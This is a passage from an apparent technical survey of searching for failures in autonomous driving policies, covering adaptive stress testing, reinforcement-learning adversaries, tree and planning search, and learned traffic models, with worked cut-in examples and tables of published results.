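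Observing the ego vehicle's response helps the search learn. It can find that braking early is promising and build on that, instead of judging each of the 150 billion sequences in the earlier example separately. A trained adversary can also adjust when the starting gap changes, whereas a fixed list of actions may make the car brake at the wrong moment. Observation does not by itself make more failures possible, because if the simulator is deterministic and the start is fixed, replaying an adversary's recorded actions would produce the same collision.

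### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure, so it needs a probability density p(x | s) for each disturbance in each scene. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, define a reward with three parts:

- a bonus R_E if the run ends in a failure;
- a penalty −d if it ends without one, where d is the miss distance, a measure of how close the run came to failure;
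- log p(x_t | s_t) at every step before the end.

The distance penalty gives the search a score to improve before it finds a failure. The log-likelihoods sum to the log-likelihood of the whole sequence, so among runs that fail, the most likely one has the highest total. The failure bonus must be large enough that an unlikely failure scores higher than a likely safe run.

### Two ways to crash at 15 metres

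Suppose the other car holds its speed for the first half-second after merging. After that, the simulator draws its acceleration every half-second from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 metre per second squared. The log-likelihood of an acceleration a is −a²/2 plus a constant. The constant is the log-likelihood of zero, the most likely draw, so leaving it out gives each draw a penalty of a²/2 for being less likely than zero.

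If the other driver brakes at 4 metres per second squared for three steps, the penalty is 3 × 8 = 24. When the ego vehicle starts to brake, the gap is 7.5 metres and the closing speed has risen to 9 metres per second. The closing speed then falls by only 2 metres per second every second, and is still about 7 metres per second when the cars collide.

If the driver brakes at 2 metres per second squared for five steps, the cost is 5 × 2 = 10. The ego vehicle starts braking with a gap of 7.75 metres and a closing speed of 8 metres per second. The closing speed now falls by 4 metres per second every second. The cars still collide, but at about 1.4 metres per second.

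The gentler sequence is e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million, times more likely. A driver who brakes hardest at first and then eases off can cause a collision that is even more likely. The totals below use a bonus of 100.

| Other driver's braking (m/s²) | Likelihood cost | Outcome | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | misses by 3.9 m | −3.9 |
| 4 for three steps | 24 | hits at 7.1 m/s | 76 |
| 2 for five steps | 10 | hits at 1.4 m/s | 90 |
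| 2.7, 2.0, 1.3, 0.6 | 6.7 | hits at 0.9 m/s | 93.3 |

With a bonus of only 2, the safe run would score higher than any of the collisions.

The objective pushes the search towards collisions that only just happen. Lee and colleagues say that their reward does not distinguish degrees of failure, and that once the search has found a failure, it only tries to increase the likelihood. An engineer who saw only the top result here would conclude that the policy hits other cars at walking pace. A tester who cares about injuries can count only impacts above a certain speed as failures, as Ben Abdessalem and colleagues did with their 30 km/h threshold. With a threshold of 5 metres per second in the cut-in, the search would have to discard both gentle collisions and look for the most likely serious one. The tester could instead add impact speed to the reward, but the search would then no longer return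 the most likely failure.

The factor of 1.2 million also depends heavily on the assumptions about how drivers behave. If the standard deviation were 2 instead of 1, the costs would fall to 6 and 2.5, and the gentler sequence would be only 33 times as likely as the other. If drivers usually accelerated at 1 metre per second squared after merging, as the yielding driver did earlier, braking at 2 would be 3 away from the average, and five steps of it would cost 22.5 instead of 10. Drawing each half-second's acceleration independently is also unrealistic, since a driver who is braking now will probably still be braking half a second later. This makes sustained braking look rarer than it is, a problem that behaviour models learned from recorded traffic can reduce.

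Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, point out that the most likely failure sets an upper limit on how likely any other failure can be. A search gives this limit only if it finds the global maximum, and they warn that it can converge to a local one. The limit also applies to each sequence separately, so many slightly different ways of braking may each be unlikely and still add up to a substantial risk.

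### Monte Carlo tree search

Adaptive stress testing can use any reinforcement learning algorithm, and two kinds have been common in driving research. One of them, Monte Carlo tree search, builds a tree of partial runs. The root is the start of the scenario, and each branch is a disturbance the search has tried from the point where the branch starts.

1. **Select.** Starting at the root, the algorithm follows the branch with the highest value of Q + c·√(ln N / n). Q is the average reward that followed this branch, N is the number of visits to the node, and n is the number of times the algorithm took the branch.
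2. **Expand.** When it reaches a point that is not yet in the tree, it adds a node there.
3. **Roll out.** It chooses random disturbances until the run ends.
4. **Update.** It uses the rewards from the run to update the averages along the path.

The square-root term raises the scores of branches the search has seldom tried. Suppose a node has ten visits. Gentle braking has an average reward of −4 over eight visits, and hard braking has −6 over the other two. With c = 5, the scores are −1.3 and −0.6, so the algorithm tries hard braking again despite its lower average.

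Acceleration is continuous, so the algorithm could keep adding new branches and never try any of them twice. Progressive widening prevents this by allowing a new branch only while a node has fewer than k·N^α branches, where N is the node's number of visits. If k and α are both 0.5, a node with 100 visits has at most five branches.

Lee and colleagues adapted the search to their aircraft tests, where they could control the simulator only through its random seed. The search picks a seed at each step, and the simulator uses it to draw a disturbance from p. To return to an earlier point, the search restarts the run and replays the same seeds. This suits traffic models that sample their next movement at random, if the tester can set the seed at every step. However, as with the seeds in Sorokin and colleagues' motorway scenario, the search can't improve a promising seed by adjusting it slightly.

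### Deep reinforcement learning

The other kind of solver trains a neural network as the adversary. The network receives the scene and outputs the mean of a normal distribution, from which the simulator draws the disturbance. After each batch of runs, the training algorithm adjusts the network so that actions followed by better-than-expected rewards become more likely. The network produces similar outputs for similar scenes, so what it learns in one scene carries over to others, whereas tree search has to learn about each branch separately.

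Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, compared the two solvers on a car approaching a pedestrian crossing at 25 miles per hour. The car's policy was not learned but a modified version of IDM that treated the nearest pedestrian in the road as a car ahead and ignored anyone who had not yet stepped off the kerb. At every step, the search set six numbers for each pedestrian: two components each for acceleration, error in measured position and error in measured velocity.

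| Pedestrians | Tree search: simulator steps | Tree search: reward | Deep learning: simulator steps | Deep learning: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, starting near the car's lane | 491 million | −131 | 0.8 million | −62 |
| One, starting 2 m farther back | 1.85 million | −38 | 0.8 million | −1.7 |
| Two | 1,610 million | −161 | 1 million | −52 |

In all three scenarios, deep reinforcement learning found failures that were more likely to occur than those tree search found. Much of the difference came from small sensor errors that tree search never reduced to zero. In the first scenario, setting those errors to zero raises tree search's reward from −131 to −71, close to deep reinforcement learning's −62.

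The step counts exaggerate the difference in speed because Koren and colleagues multiplied the average for one tree search by 100, to allow for repeated searches. A single search needed an average of 4.9 million steps to find a collision in the first scenario and 16.1 million in the third, still far more than deep learning needed. In the second scenario it needed only 18,500, because a pedestrian who keeps walking is hit, so almost any search finds the collision.

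The reward also used −log(1 + M) instead of the log-likelihood, which can change which failure ranks highest. M is the Mahalanobis distance, a measure of how far a disturbance lies from the average in standard deviations. In the cut-in, the penalty is 4.8 for braking at 4 metres per second squared for three steps and 5.5 for braking at 2 for five steps. The violent collision therefore ranks above the gentle one, although it is 1.2 million times less likely under the assumed distribution. Using M itself gives penalties of 12 and 10, which restores the order but leaves the two close together. A tester who wants the most likely failure should check that the penalty is the log-likelihood.

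### Unavoidable and repetitive failures

In two of the three crossing scenarios, the search made a pedestrian turn towards the car, and Koren and colleagues blamed the pedestrian for the collision. The second scenario was more useful because it exposed a fault in the policy, which did not respond to people about to step into the road.

Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, found the same problem in a scenario with two cars and two pedestrians. They used tree search to find 25 failures, and in all 25 the leading car stopped before the crossing and a pedestrian then came too close to it. The policy could not have prevented any of these failures. The search kept finding them because its reward counts any contact or near-contact as a failure and gives no credit for finding a new kind.

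To get more varied failures, they added a reward for differing from failures already found. They measured this difference by dividing each path into the same number of segments and averaging the distances between the centres of corresponding segments. The search again returned 25 failures.

| Type of failure | Original reward | With reward for difference |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian comes too close to the car | 25 | 15 |
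| Car comes too close to a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
| Following car comes too close to the leading car | 0 | 6 |

Ten of the 25 failures now pointed to possible faults in the policy. However, distance between paths is a crude measure of variety, because a pedestrian can walk into a stopped car from many directions.

In a separate test with one pedestrian, Corso and colleagues counted a collision as a failure only if the car had responded improperly, under the RSS rules, for more than a set share of the run. They trained one adversary with the original reward and another with the RSS reward, and drew 1,000 action sequences from each. With the original reward, the car was not at fault in the most common type of collision. With the RSS reward, it had responded improperly at some point in every collision, and for more than a quarter of the run in most of them. In one example, sensor errors led the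 car to drive straight at the pedestrian without stopping. They did not combine the two changes, so it is unclear whether one search could find failures that are both varied and the policy's fault.

### Searching without a distance penalty

To use the distance penalty, a tester must know what counts as "close to failure", which is harder for some requirements than for others. Without the penalty, the reward can lead the search away from failures. Every unusual action lowers the reward, and the bonus comes only after a series of them, so an adversary may learn to avoid unusual actions.

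Koren and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, removed the penalty from the crossing scenario and moved the pedestrian back, so that a collision required unlikely actions. With runs of up to 50 steps, tree search found failures but deep reinforcement learning found none. When they halved the time step and allowed 100 steps, tree search found none either. Go-explore found failures in both cases. It keeps a pool of points reached in earlier runs, returns to one by replaying the actions that led there, and continues with random actions. This helps in long runs because the search can explore later steps without having to rediscover the earlier ones.

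The failures that go-explore found were not especially likely. Koren and Kochenderfer improved them by training a neural network, first from the last step of a failing run and then from earlier and earlier steps. The same procedure also improved the failures found by the other two solvers. The training batches were ten times as large as those in the original search, so the improvement required much more simulation.

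### Planning-based search

Planning algorithms from robotics can also search step by step. One example is the rapidly-exploring random tree (RRT), which was designed to find a robot's path through a cluttered space. For falsification, RRT picks a random target scene and finds the closest scene already in the tree. It then applies a disturbance there for a short time and adds the resulting scene as a new branch. It repeats this until a branch violates the requirement. RRT needs no reward because the random targets make the tree grow into unexplored parts of the space.

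The algorithm needs a measure of distance between scenes, which Lee and colleagues note is hard to define when a scene mixes quantities of different types and scales. In traffic, two scenes with nearly identical positions may be very different if a driver has decided to merge in one but not in the other. The algorithm also has to read the simulator's state and restart from it.

Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues use a planner differently in *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments*. Each point in their tree is a complete scenario together with the run it produced, and each branch changes the scenario slightly. They tested a neural network, trained by reinforcement learning, that steers a car from lidar images. The search placed three fixed obstacles on a winding track to make the car crash, so it did not control other drivers' actions.

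Moving an obstacle affects the run only from the moment the car could detect the change, so the algorithm keeps the run up to that point and simulates only the rest. The table shows the average effort to find one failure, over 20 attempts for each method. A control loop is one cycle in which the car observes the track and updates its commands.

| Method | Short track: tests | Short track: control loops | Long track: tests | Long track: control loops |
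|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random placement | 84 | 3,009 | 240 | 21,726 |
| Genetic algorithm | 96 | 3,457 | 211 | 19,357 |
| Bayesian optimisation | 59 | 2,199 | 156 | 14,411 |
| Simplified RRT | 57 | 1,766 | 110 | 7,518 |

The simplified RRT, which compares scenarios only by where their obstacles are, needed about a third as much simulation as random placement on the long track. Most of this saving came from running fewer tests, but reusing the start of earlier runs also reduced the simulation per test by a quarter. The advantage over Bayesian optimisation is less certain, because Elimelech and colleagues ran that method with a standard software package's default settings.

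Reuse would save less with reactive traffic. If the search moves a parked van that the ego vehicle cannot yet see, another driver may already see it and change lane. The simulator would have to restart from the moment any road user could first respond to the change, which may be long before the ego vehicle can see the van.

### Adversaries that drive

In adaptive stress testing, a single search controls every pedestrian and every sensor error at once. Another approach trains an adversarial driver that has its own view of the road and the normal controls of a car.

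*Reinforcement Learning for Falsification of Dynamic Driving Scenarios* (Chang, Vargas and colleagues, 2026) trains an adversary that receives lidar data and controls its own throttle and steering. It drives in front of several cars and tries to make them violate a safe distance between one another, while staying safe itself. The cars behind use rule-based cruise control, and MOBIL chooses their lane changes. The paper compares the adversary with cross-entropy search, which chooses the settings of a manoeuvre template. Each method had 1,000 runs, and results were averaged over four repetitions.

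| Scenario | Method | Counterexamples | Seconds per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-lane line of cars | Cross-entropy | 528 | 3.6 |
| Single-lane line of cars | Trained adversary | 104 | 7.3 |
| Several lanes | Cross-entropy | 118 | 2.2 |
| Several lanes | Trained adversary | 155 | 7.2 |

In a single lane, the adversary can do little except speed up and slow down, and the template worked far better than the trained adversary. With several lanes, where steering gives it more options, the adversary found about 30% more counterexamples. However, its runs took over three times as long, so it found about 80 counterexamples per hour, compared with about 190 for cross-entropy search. The adversary's multi-lane collisions scored higher for risk, on a measure based on the cars' speed, braking and distance apart.

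In *Adversarial Testing with Reinforcement Learning*, Doreste, Biagiola and Tonella tested a driving policy they had trained by reinforcement learning on a simulated two-lane motorway, with an IDM car in front. Once a second, the policy could change lane, speed up, slow down or do nothing. The adversary replaced the car in front and began as a copy of the trained policy, so it could already drive. It was rewarded for speed, lane-keeping, getting closer to the ego vehicle and colliding with it. The run ended if the ego vehicle overtook, which stopped the adversary from learning to ram it from behind.

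The policy almost never crashed behind an IDM car, but it crashed in 39% of runs when the car in front acted at random and in 95% when the trained adversary drove it. Doreste and colleagues intended the reward for good driving to discourage unavoidable collisions, but they did not check how many collisions the policy could have avoided. They report that the cars started only 0.5 to 2 metres apart and that the average run with the adversary lasted about three seconds. The high crash rate even with random actions suggests that the starting positions caused many of the crashes.

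### Compared with searching over parameters

*Dynasto* (Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison with parameter search. It reused learned policies from the Doreste study and counted a collision only if the adversary was at a safe distance when it began its manoeuvre. Each method was limited to 4,000 test runs.

A genetic algorithm that chose a fixed list of actions in advance found more of these valid failures than the Doreste adversary, which could react at every step. Humeniuk and colleagues think this is because the Doreste reward treats all collisions alike. When they trained a new adversary with a bonus only for valid failures, it found more of them than the genetic algorithm had. Reacting at every step seems to help, but a poorly chosen reward can outweigh that benefit.

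The largest gain came from combining the two kinds of search. Dynasto trains the adversary for 3,000 runs and records its actions in every valid failure. It then replays those actions in another 1,000 runs while a genetic algorithm varies the cars' starting positions, lanes, headings and speeds. It found 60 to 70% more valid failures than the trained adversary alone. The adversary had trained from a narrow range of starting conditions, and many of its manoeuvres also caused collisions from other starting conditions. The failures included not braking for a slowing car and changing lane into a car alongside. The tests used a two-dimensional simulator with two cars, so they do not show how the methods compare in dense traffic.

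Step-by-step search can reach failures that a short parameter list leaves out, such as every collision in the cut-in at 15 metres, but it usually needs more simulation. In the first crossing scenario, deep reinforcement learning used 800,000 steps, or at least 8,000 runs of no more than 100 steps each. If each run took 30 seconds, roughly the time CARLA needed for a pedestrian crossing, 8,000 runs would take about 67 hours on one computer. The parameter searches by Sorokin and colleagues needed only a few hundred runs each. A trained adversary can keep producing failures with little extra computation, which makes up for some of the computation spent on training if the policy stays the same.

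The adversary may be of little use once the policy changes. Doreste and colleagues continued training their driving policy against the adversary that had made it crash in up to 100% of runs. After this retraining, the policy did not crash at all, because it had learned to slow to the minimum speed of 20 metres per second and keep its distance. The adversary did not learn during the retraining, and they did not train a new one against the improved policy. The policy had learned to deal with one opponent, and a new adversary might have found other weaknesses. A developer who tests later releases against an old adversary may therefore see a failure rate of zero from a policy that is still unsafe.

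Lee and colleagues' differential adaptive stress testing compares two releases of a system. It runs the new and old systems in parallel simulators and rewards disturbances that make only the new one fail. This could reveal faults introduced by retraining without returning every failure the two versions share. With reactive traffic, however, a crash by only the new policy is as ambiguous as a replayed counterexample, because the other drivers may have responded differently to the new policy than to the old one.

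## Searching within realistic driving behaviour

An adversary with free control of another car can nearly always cause a crash, and the tester then has to judge whether anyone drives like that. The adaptive stress testing example assumed that accelerations follow a normal distribution. A traffic model fitted to recorded driving can replace that assumption. The search then looks for failures among movements that are likely under the model, given the road and the surrounding cars.

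### The combined objective

Let x be the movement of the other road users, q(x) the probability density that the traffic model assigns to it, and E(x) a cost that falls as the run gets closer to a collision. The search minimises

J(x) = E(x) − w·log q(x),

where w is the realism weight. A large w keeps the driving ordinary, and a small w lets the search accept stranger driving in exchange for more danger.

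The following values are for the cut-in with a starting gap of 15 metres, and E is the robustness. To keep the arithmetic simple, q is still the normal distribution from the stress-testing example, without its normalising constant.

| Other driver's braking (m/s²) | −log q | E (m) | J, w = 1 | J, w = 0.5 | J, w = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 3.92 | **3.9** | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| 2.7, 2.0, 1.3, 0.6 | 6.7 | −0.07 | 6.6 | **3.3** | 1.3 |
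| 2 for five steps | 10 | −0.25 | 9.8 | 4.8 | 1.8 |
| 4 for three steps | 24 | −4.58 | 19.4 | 7.4 | **0.2** |

With w = 1, the safe run has the lowest J, so the search misses all three collisions. With w = 0.5, the search returns the most likely collision. With w = 0.2, it returns the violent one, which is over 30 million times less likely. A tester can avoid the last result by giving every collision the same E, much as adaptive stress testing gives every failure the same bonus. But w must still be small enough for a collision to have a lower J than the safe run, and the formula doesn't give that threshold.

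### Searching a traffic model's hidden variables

*Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior* (Rempe, Philion et al., 2021) introduced STRIVE, a search method that uses a learned traffic model. The model is a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each vehicle's future movement into a few hidden variables, in this case 32 numbers, and expands them again. One part of the network takes a map and the last two seconds of traffic and computes a normal distribution over each vehicle's hidden variables. Another part, the decoder, turns any values of these variables into six seconds of driving. The decoder passes its output through a simple model of how a car steers, so even unlikely values give a path that a car could physically follow.

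The search starts from a recorded scene and finds the hidden variables that reproduce it. It then repeats four steps 200 times.

1. **Decode.** The decoder turns the current hidden variables into paths for all the other vehicles.
2. **Run.** The driving policy drives among those vehicles.
3. **Match.** The search adjusts the hidden variables of the model's own copy of the ego vehicle until that copy follows roughly the path the policy took.
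4. **Attack.** It adjusts the other vehicles' hidden variables to bring one of them closer to the copy.

The network includes a copy of the ego vehicle because the policy is a black box. The search can compute how a small change in another car's path would alter the distance to the copy, but not the distance to the real ego vehicle. For a rule-based policy, the copy ended up an average of 1.23 metres from the true position.

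The attack step also penalises unlikely hidden variables, departures from the recorded scene, driving off the road and collisions between other vehicles. Rempe and colleagues set the weights of these terms by looking at a small set of results. The search's distance term gives most weight to whichever car and moment are already closest to a collision, so the search does not choose an adversary in advance. The other cars adapt around that car.

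Rempe and colleagues started with 1,200 recorded scenes and kept only those in which a collision looked feasible, which left fewer than 500. The rule-based policy crashed in 1.2% of these before the search and in 27.4% after it. They also used a replayed ego vehicle to compare STRIVE with a search that set one car's accelerations directly. In scenes where both methods caused a collision, STRIVE's adversary accelerated or braked about half as hard on average (0.98 against 2.00 metres per second squared) and left the road less often (10.8% against 16.5%).

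However, Rempe and colleagues hardly applied the realism penalty to the car most likely to cause the crash. The training data contained no collisions, and they found that a large penalty made it difficult for any car to hit the ego vehicle. They therefore reduced the penalty's weight to 0.005 for that car and kept it at 1 for bystanders.

### Steering a diffusion model

A search can use guidance to change a trajectory while a diffusion model is generating it. Each time the model removes some noise, the search estimates the finished trajectory from the current noisy version, computes E for that estimate, and shifts the trajectory slightly in the direction that lowers E. The model then continues removing noise, which tends to pull the trajectory back towards ordinary driving. Guidance does not require retraining the model, so a tester can get a different kind of adversary by writing a different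 E.

*SAFE-SIM* (Chang, Pittaluga and colleagues, 2023) applies guidance to adversaries in closed-loop simulation. It can be hard to write an E for a particular type of collision, so the tester can also propose a rough path. The diffusion model starts from that path instead of pure noise, so the path determines the type of collision and the model generates the detailed driving. *Safety-Critical Traffic Simulation with Guided Latent Diffusion Model* (2025) combines guidance with hidden variables like STRIVE's.

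Pal, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *One Diffusion Model, Two Roles*, applied guidance to fast traffic in nuPlan. They write the combined objective as a probability distribution,

p(x) ∝ q(x)·e^(−β·E(x)),

whose most likely x is the one that minimises J with w = 1/β. Their E depends on the manoeuvre:

- For a cut-in, it is the average squared sideways distance between the adversary and the centre of the ego vehicle's lane.
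- For braking, it is the squared distance by which the adversary gets ahead of a target schedule. If the schedule allows 16 metres in the next second and the estimated trajectory covers 18, the cost at that moment is 2² = 4, and guidance pulls the estimate back.
- For a crossing conflict, it depends on how soon and how closely the two vehicles would pass if neither changed speed.

The crossing cost can send the adversary straight at the ego vehicle's current position and leave the policy no time to react. To avoid this, Pal and colleagues aim the adversary at where the ego vehicle will be slightly later.

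They tested two diffusion-based policies on 25 scenes in which one car cut in and braked. The other vehicles followed IDM.

| Policy | nuPlan score without → with adversary | At-fault collisions without → with adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Planner | 80 → 67 | 4% → 23% |
| Their modified version | 85 → 54 | 4% → 26% |

The policy with the better ordinary score lost more. The evidence for this comes from the overall scores, because the difference in collisions is less than one scene in 25. Neither policy tried to steer around the adversary, even where braking could not prevent the collision. Pal and colleagues picked the scenes by hand and say this may have introduced bias.

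To check realism, they compared the adversary's speed, accelerations and jerk with those of normal driving, and got values similar to SAFE-SIM's. This check measures only the car's motion, not the reasons for it, so a smooth cut-in that no sensible driver would attempt could still do well.

### Choosing among predicted trajectories

Instead of generating a new trajectory, a search can pick one from a list. In Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *CAT*, a prediction network proposes 32 possible eight-second futures for one nearby car, each with a probability. The search also stores up to five paths that the ego vehicle took in earlier runs of the same scene. Each candidate future Yᵢ then gets the score

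P(Yᵢ) · Σⱼ P(ego path j) · Cᵢⱼ.

Cᵢⱼ is zero if candidate i and ego path j never collide. If they do, Cᵢⱼ is 0.99ᵏ, where k is the time step of first contact. Later collisions count for less because predictions become less reliable further ahead. The search picks the candidate with the highest score and replays it against the policy.

Suppose the predictor gives three futures for the cut-in: the other car holds its speed (probability 0.80), brakes gently (0.15) or brakes hard (0.05). The search has five equally likely ego paths. The other car hits none of them if it holds its speed, one if it brakes gently and all five if it brakes hard. Ignoring the small time factor, the scores are 0.80 × 0 = 0, 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03 and 0.05 × 1 = 0.05, so the search picks hard braking.

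Taking the logarithm of this score gives the combined objective again, with w = 1 and E = −log(chance of collision). A candidate that never collides has an infinite E, so any colliding candidate ranks above every safe one, however improbable it is. Realism therefore depends mostly on the predictor generating 32 believable futures. If none of them causes a collision, the method finds no attack.

Zhang and colleagues compared CAT with STRIVE on 100 scenes from Waymo's motion dataset. The table gives the share of scenes in which the ego vehicle crashed.

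| Ego vehicle | Unmodified traffic | STRIVE | CAT, one stored path | CAT, five stored paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replays its recorded path | 0% | 85% | 91% | 91% |
| Follows IDM | 34% | 82% | 71% | 86% |
| Policy trained by reinforcement learning | 14% | 66% | 62% | 69% |

CAT with five stored paths took 3.3 seconds per scene, and STRIVE took about two and a half minutes. Storing more ego paths made no difference when the ego vehicle could not respond, but it helped against the two ego vehicles that could. In the first column, the IDM car crashed in a third of the scenes before the search had changed anything, probably because the replayed traffic did not react to it. Some of the crashes in the other columns may have the same cause.

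### Fixed and recomputed adversaries

In the simplest attacks, the search computes the adversary's path once, against the ego vehicle's recorded route, and never checks what the policy does.

If the recorded ego vehicle in the cut-in starts braking after 1 second, the other car can cause a collision by braking at 2 m/s² for 2.5 seconds. If the policy under test starts braking after 0.9 seconds, the same attack misses by 0.9 metres. A search that scores the attack against the recording still counts the attack as a success.

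A search that runs the policy can detect the miss and try again. If the other car brakes at 2.5 metres per second squared, the collision happens again. STRIVE does this by running the policy at every iteration, and CAT does it by storing the paths from earlier runs. In both, the adversary's path can change only between runs.

SAFE-SIM and the method of Pal and colleagues recompute the adversary's path during the run, as the reinforcement-learning adversaries of the previous section do. This can produce a different kind of unrealistic behaviour, in which the adversary recalculates a collision course at every step and follows the ego vehicle through each evasive move. Every step may look normal, but no ordinary driver would chase another car like this. Guiding the adversary towards a manoeuvre such as a lane change reduces this risk, because the cost function no longer rewards hitting the ego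 vehicle.

### When the policy may respond

Attacks aimed at a recorded path succeed much less often against a policy that can brake or steer. In *KG-ASG*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) measured this drop for a method that builds on CAT. A small language model, trained on descriptions of common crash types, first selects a type of collision that suits the scene and the car that should cause it. It can also assign up to two supporting cars, which may block the ego vehicle's escape but must not touch it. The search then chooses each car's path from 32 predicted ones.

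The attack succeeded in 92.6% of scenes against a replayed ego vehicle and in 39.0% against a policy trained by reinforcement learning. CAT's success rate fell from 91.4% to 30.3% by the same measures, although Wang and colleagues took CAT's figures from other work. CAT's own paper reports 69% against a different learned policy, so these rates depend heavily on the policy under attack.

A scripted attack that overwrote the other car's path had a higher success rate against the learned policy, at 65.6%. But its penalty for implausible motion was 114, compared with about 3 for both KG-ASG and CAT. In this comparison, keeping the driving believable considerably lowered the search's success rate.

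After each failed attempt, Wang and colleagues' search takes the path the ego vehicle actually drove as its new target and adjusts the next attack to how the ego vehicle escaped. If the ego vehicle braked early, the next attack comes later and leaves less room to brake. If it steered away, the next attack blocks that side. The search may retry up to five times, and the policy does not change.

| Ego vehicle's controller | Success without feedback | Success with feedback | Gain (percentage points) |
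|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | 47.4% | 55.4% | 8.0 ± 2.5 |
| Cruise | 44.6% | 51.8% | 7.2 ± 2.3 |
| Expert | 39.0% | 53.0% | 14.0 ± 3.2 |

Feedback recovered only part of the loss, and some of the gain may come from having more attempts. Even with feedback, nearly half the scenes ended without a successful attack. Those scenes may still be unsafe, because the search starts from only 32 predicted paths per car and makes small changes to them.

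Wang and colleagues also filtered out paths that broke traffic rules or physical limits. Against a replayed ego vehicle, removing all the filters raised success only from 92.4% to 96.2%, so requiring realism reduces success only slightly when the target cannot respond. Even with all the filters on, 13.0% of attacks exceeded the acceleration limit and 19.4% exceeded the sideways acceleration limit.

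### Attacks built for one policy

All the searches described so far give the policy a list of objects. A policy that drives from camera images also needs rendered video. In *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*, Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026) put the rendering time for a five-second scene at about 1.4 hours on a graphics processor. They avoided rendering during the search by building a copy of each policy that needs less computation. The copy keeps the policy's planning network unchanged, but a small adapter feeds it the true positions of other road users in place of what the cameras detect.

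This copy cannot reveal perception failures. Seyam and colleagues first checked how much this matters by testing two policies on NeuroNCAP, a closed-loop benchmark in which a camera-driven policy meets a stationary, oncoming or crossing vehicle. DiffusionDrive had detected the other vehicle in 95.9% of the episodes in which it crashed, and SparseDrive in 95.8%. Most of the failures were therefore in planning, which the copy preserves.

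The search adjusts one car's steering and acceleration to bring it into the path that the copy plans. It keeps the driving realistic by limiting steering, acceleration and jerk, rather than by using a learned traffic model. To avoid finding the same attack repeatedly, it sorts attacks into a grid by timing and angle of approach, and keeps the closest one in each cell. It discards scenes in which a separate solver finds no safe escape path. Finding 50 scenes took about 30 hours of processor time, compared with an estimated 4,300 hours if the search had rendered every candidate.

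The copies were only moderately accurate. On ordinary recorded scenes, 60% of the collisions predicted by SparseDrive's copy also happened with the real policy, as did 67% of those predicted by DiffusionDrive's. Each copy missed more than 40% of the real policy's collisions. When Seyam and colleagues rendered the 50 attacks on each policy, SparseDrive hit the attacker in 32 and DiffusionDrive in 26. A tester using this method would have to check every predicted failure on the real policy, and would still miss many real ones.

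Seyam and colleagues retrained on the scenes, with the safe escape as the example to imitate, and compared the result with retraining on 50 scenes from other sources. The closed-loop rates below are from NeuroNCAP. The open-loop rates are from Challenger, a benchmark of rendered videos of adversarial traffic.

| Extra training scenes | SparseDrive, closed loop | DiffusionDrive, closed loop | DiffusionDrive, open loop |
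|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0% | 37.5% | 1.67% |
| Recovering from small errors, no adversary | 23.8% | 34.7% | 0.86% |
| Scripted adversaries | 17.9% | 34.3% | 0.78% |
| Scenes made by Challenger's own method | 19.1% | 38.8% | 0.63% |
| Attacks on the other policy | 15.7% | 30.8% | not reported |
| Attacks on the same policy | 12.2% | 19.2% | 1.02% |

Attacks on the same policy reduced the closed-loop collision rate most, from 28.0% to 12.2% for SparseDrive and from 37.5% to 19.2% for DiffusionDrive. Collision rates in ordinary driving did not increase.

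The training sets rank very differently in the open-loop column. Training on Challenger's own scenes gave DiffusionDrive its best open-loop collision rate and its worst closed-loop one, and Seyam and colleagues conclude that open-loop scores on Challenger do not track closed-loop safety. One reason is that the benchmark's adversaries pass close to the recorded ego vehicle without hitting it, and the recorded driver does not react. A policy trained on such scenes learns to stay on its path, which scores well in open loop and badly when the other car is on a collision course.

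### Transfer and fresh searches

The results above suggest that failures found in one policy are only partly reusable for another. DiffusionDrive's collision rate fell by 18.3 percentage points after training on attacks aimed at it, but by only 6.7 after training on attacks aimed at SparseDrive. The difference was smaller for SparseDrive, whose rate fell by 15.8 points after training on attacks aimed at it and by 12.3 after training on those aimed at DiffusionDrive. The attacks on DiffusionDrive were mostly cut-ins, while those on SparseDrive also included head-on approaches and sudden braking.

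This evidence is indirect because it measures how useful the scenes were for training, not how often one policy crashed in the other's scenes. But it fits the results from KG-ASG, in which attacks planned against a recorded path often failed against a policy that drove differently. Old counterexamples are still worth running on a new policy because doing so takes few resources.

Like Doreste and colleagues, Seyam and colleagues did not search again after retraining, so the lower collision rates show improvement only on a fixed benchmark. Rempe and colleagues also tested on old attacks after retuning their rule-based policy on STRIVE's scenes. The policy's collision rate on attacks held out from the tuning fell from 68.6% to 51.4%, but its rate in ordinary scenes rose from 4.6% to 6.0% because a single group of settings could not suit both kinds of traffic. With a second group of settings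 for dangerous situations, the rates were 54.3% on the held-out attacks and 4.6% in ordinary scenes.

In the CAT study, Zhang and colleagues trained policies by reinforcement learning in several ways, then ran a fresh CAT search against each finished policy in 100 new scenes.

| Traffic during training | Crashes in recorded traffic | Crashes after a fresh search | Route completed after a fresh search |
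|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded only | 19.9% | 43.3% | 63.5% |
| Scripted attacks | 15.6% | 30.3% | 56.7% |
| Attacks computed once, against the recorded ego path | 17.2% | 37.0% | 63.5% |
| Attacks recomputed as the policy learned | 13.4% | 28.2% | 67.6% |

Retraining helped, and it helped more when the attacks were updated as the policy changed. Retraining on scripted attacks gave almost as low a crash rate, but the policy became overcautious and completed less of its route. Even the best policy crashed in 28% of the scenes when a new search was run against it. The adversary may not have caused some of those crashes, since the same policy crashed in 13% of scenes with recorded traffic. But the new search used the same algorithm as the training, and a different one might have found more crashes.

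### The prior is weakest where crashes happen

Recorded driving contains very few crashes, so any learned traffic model has almost no data on the behaviour that the search is meant to find. Its q(x) may be accurate for ordinary merging but little better than a guess for the hard braking that causes a collision.

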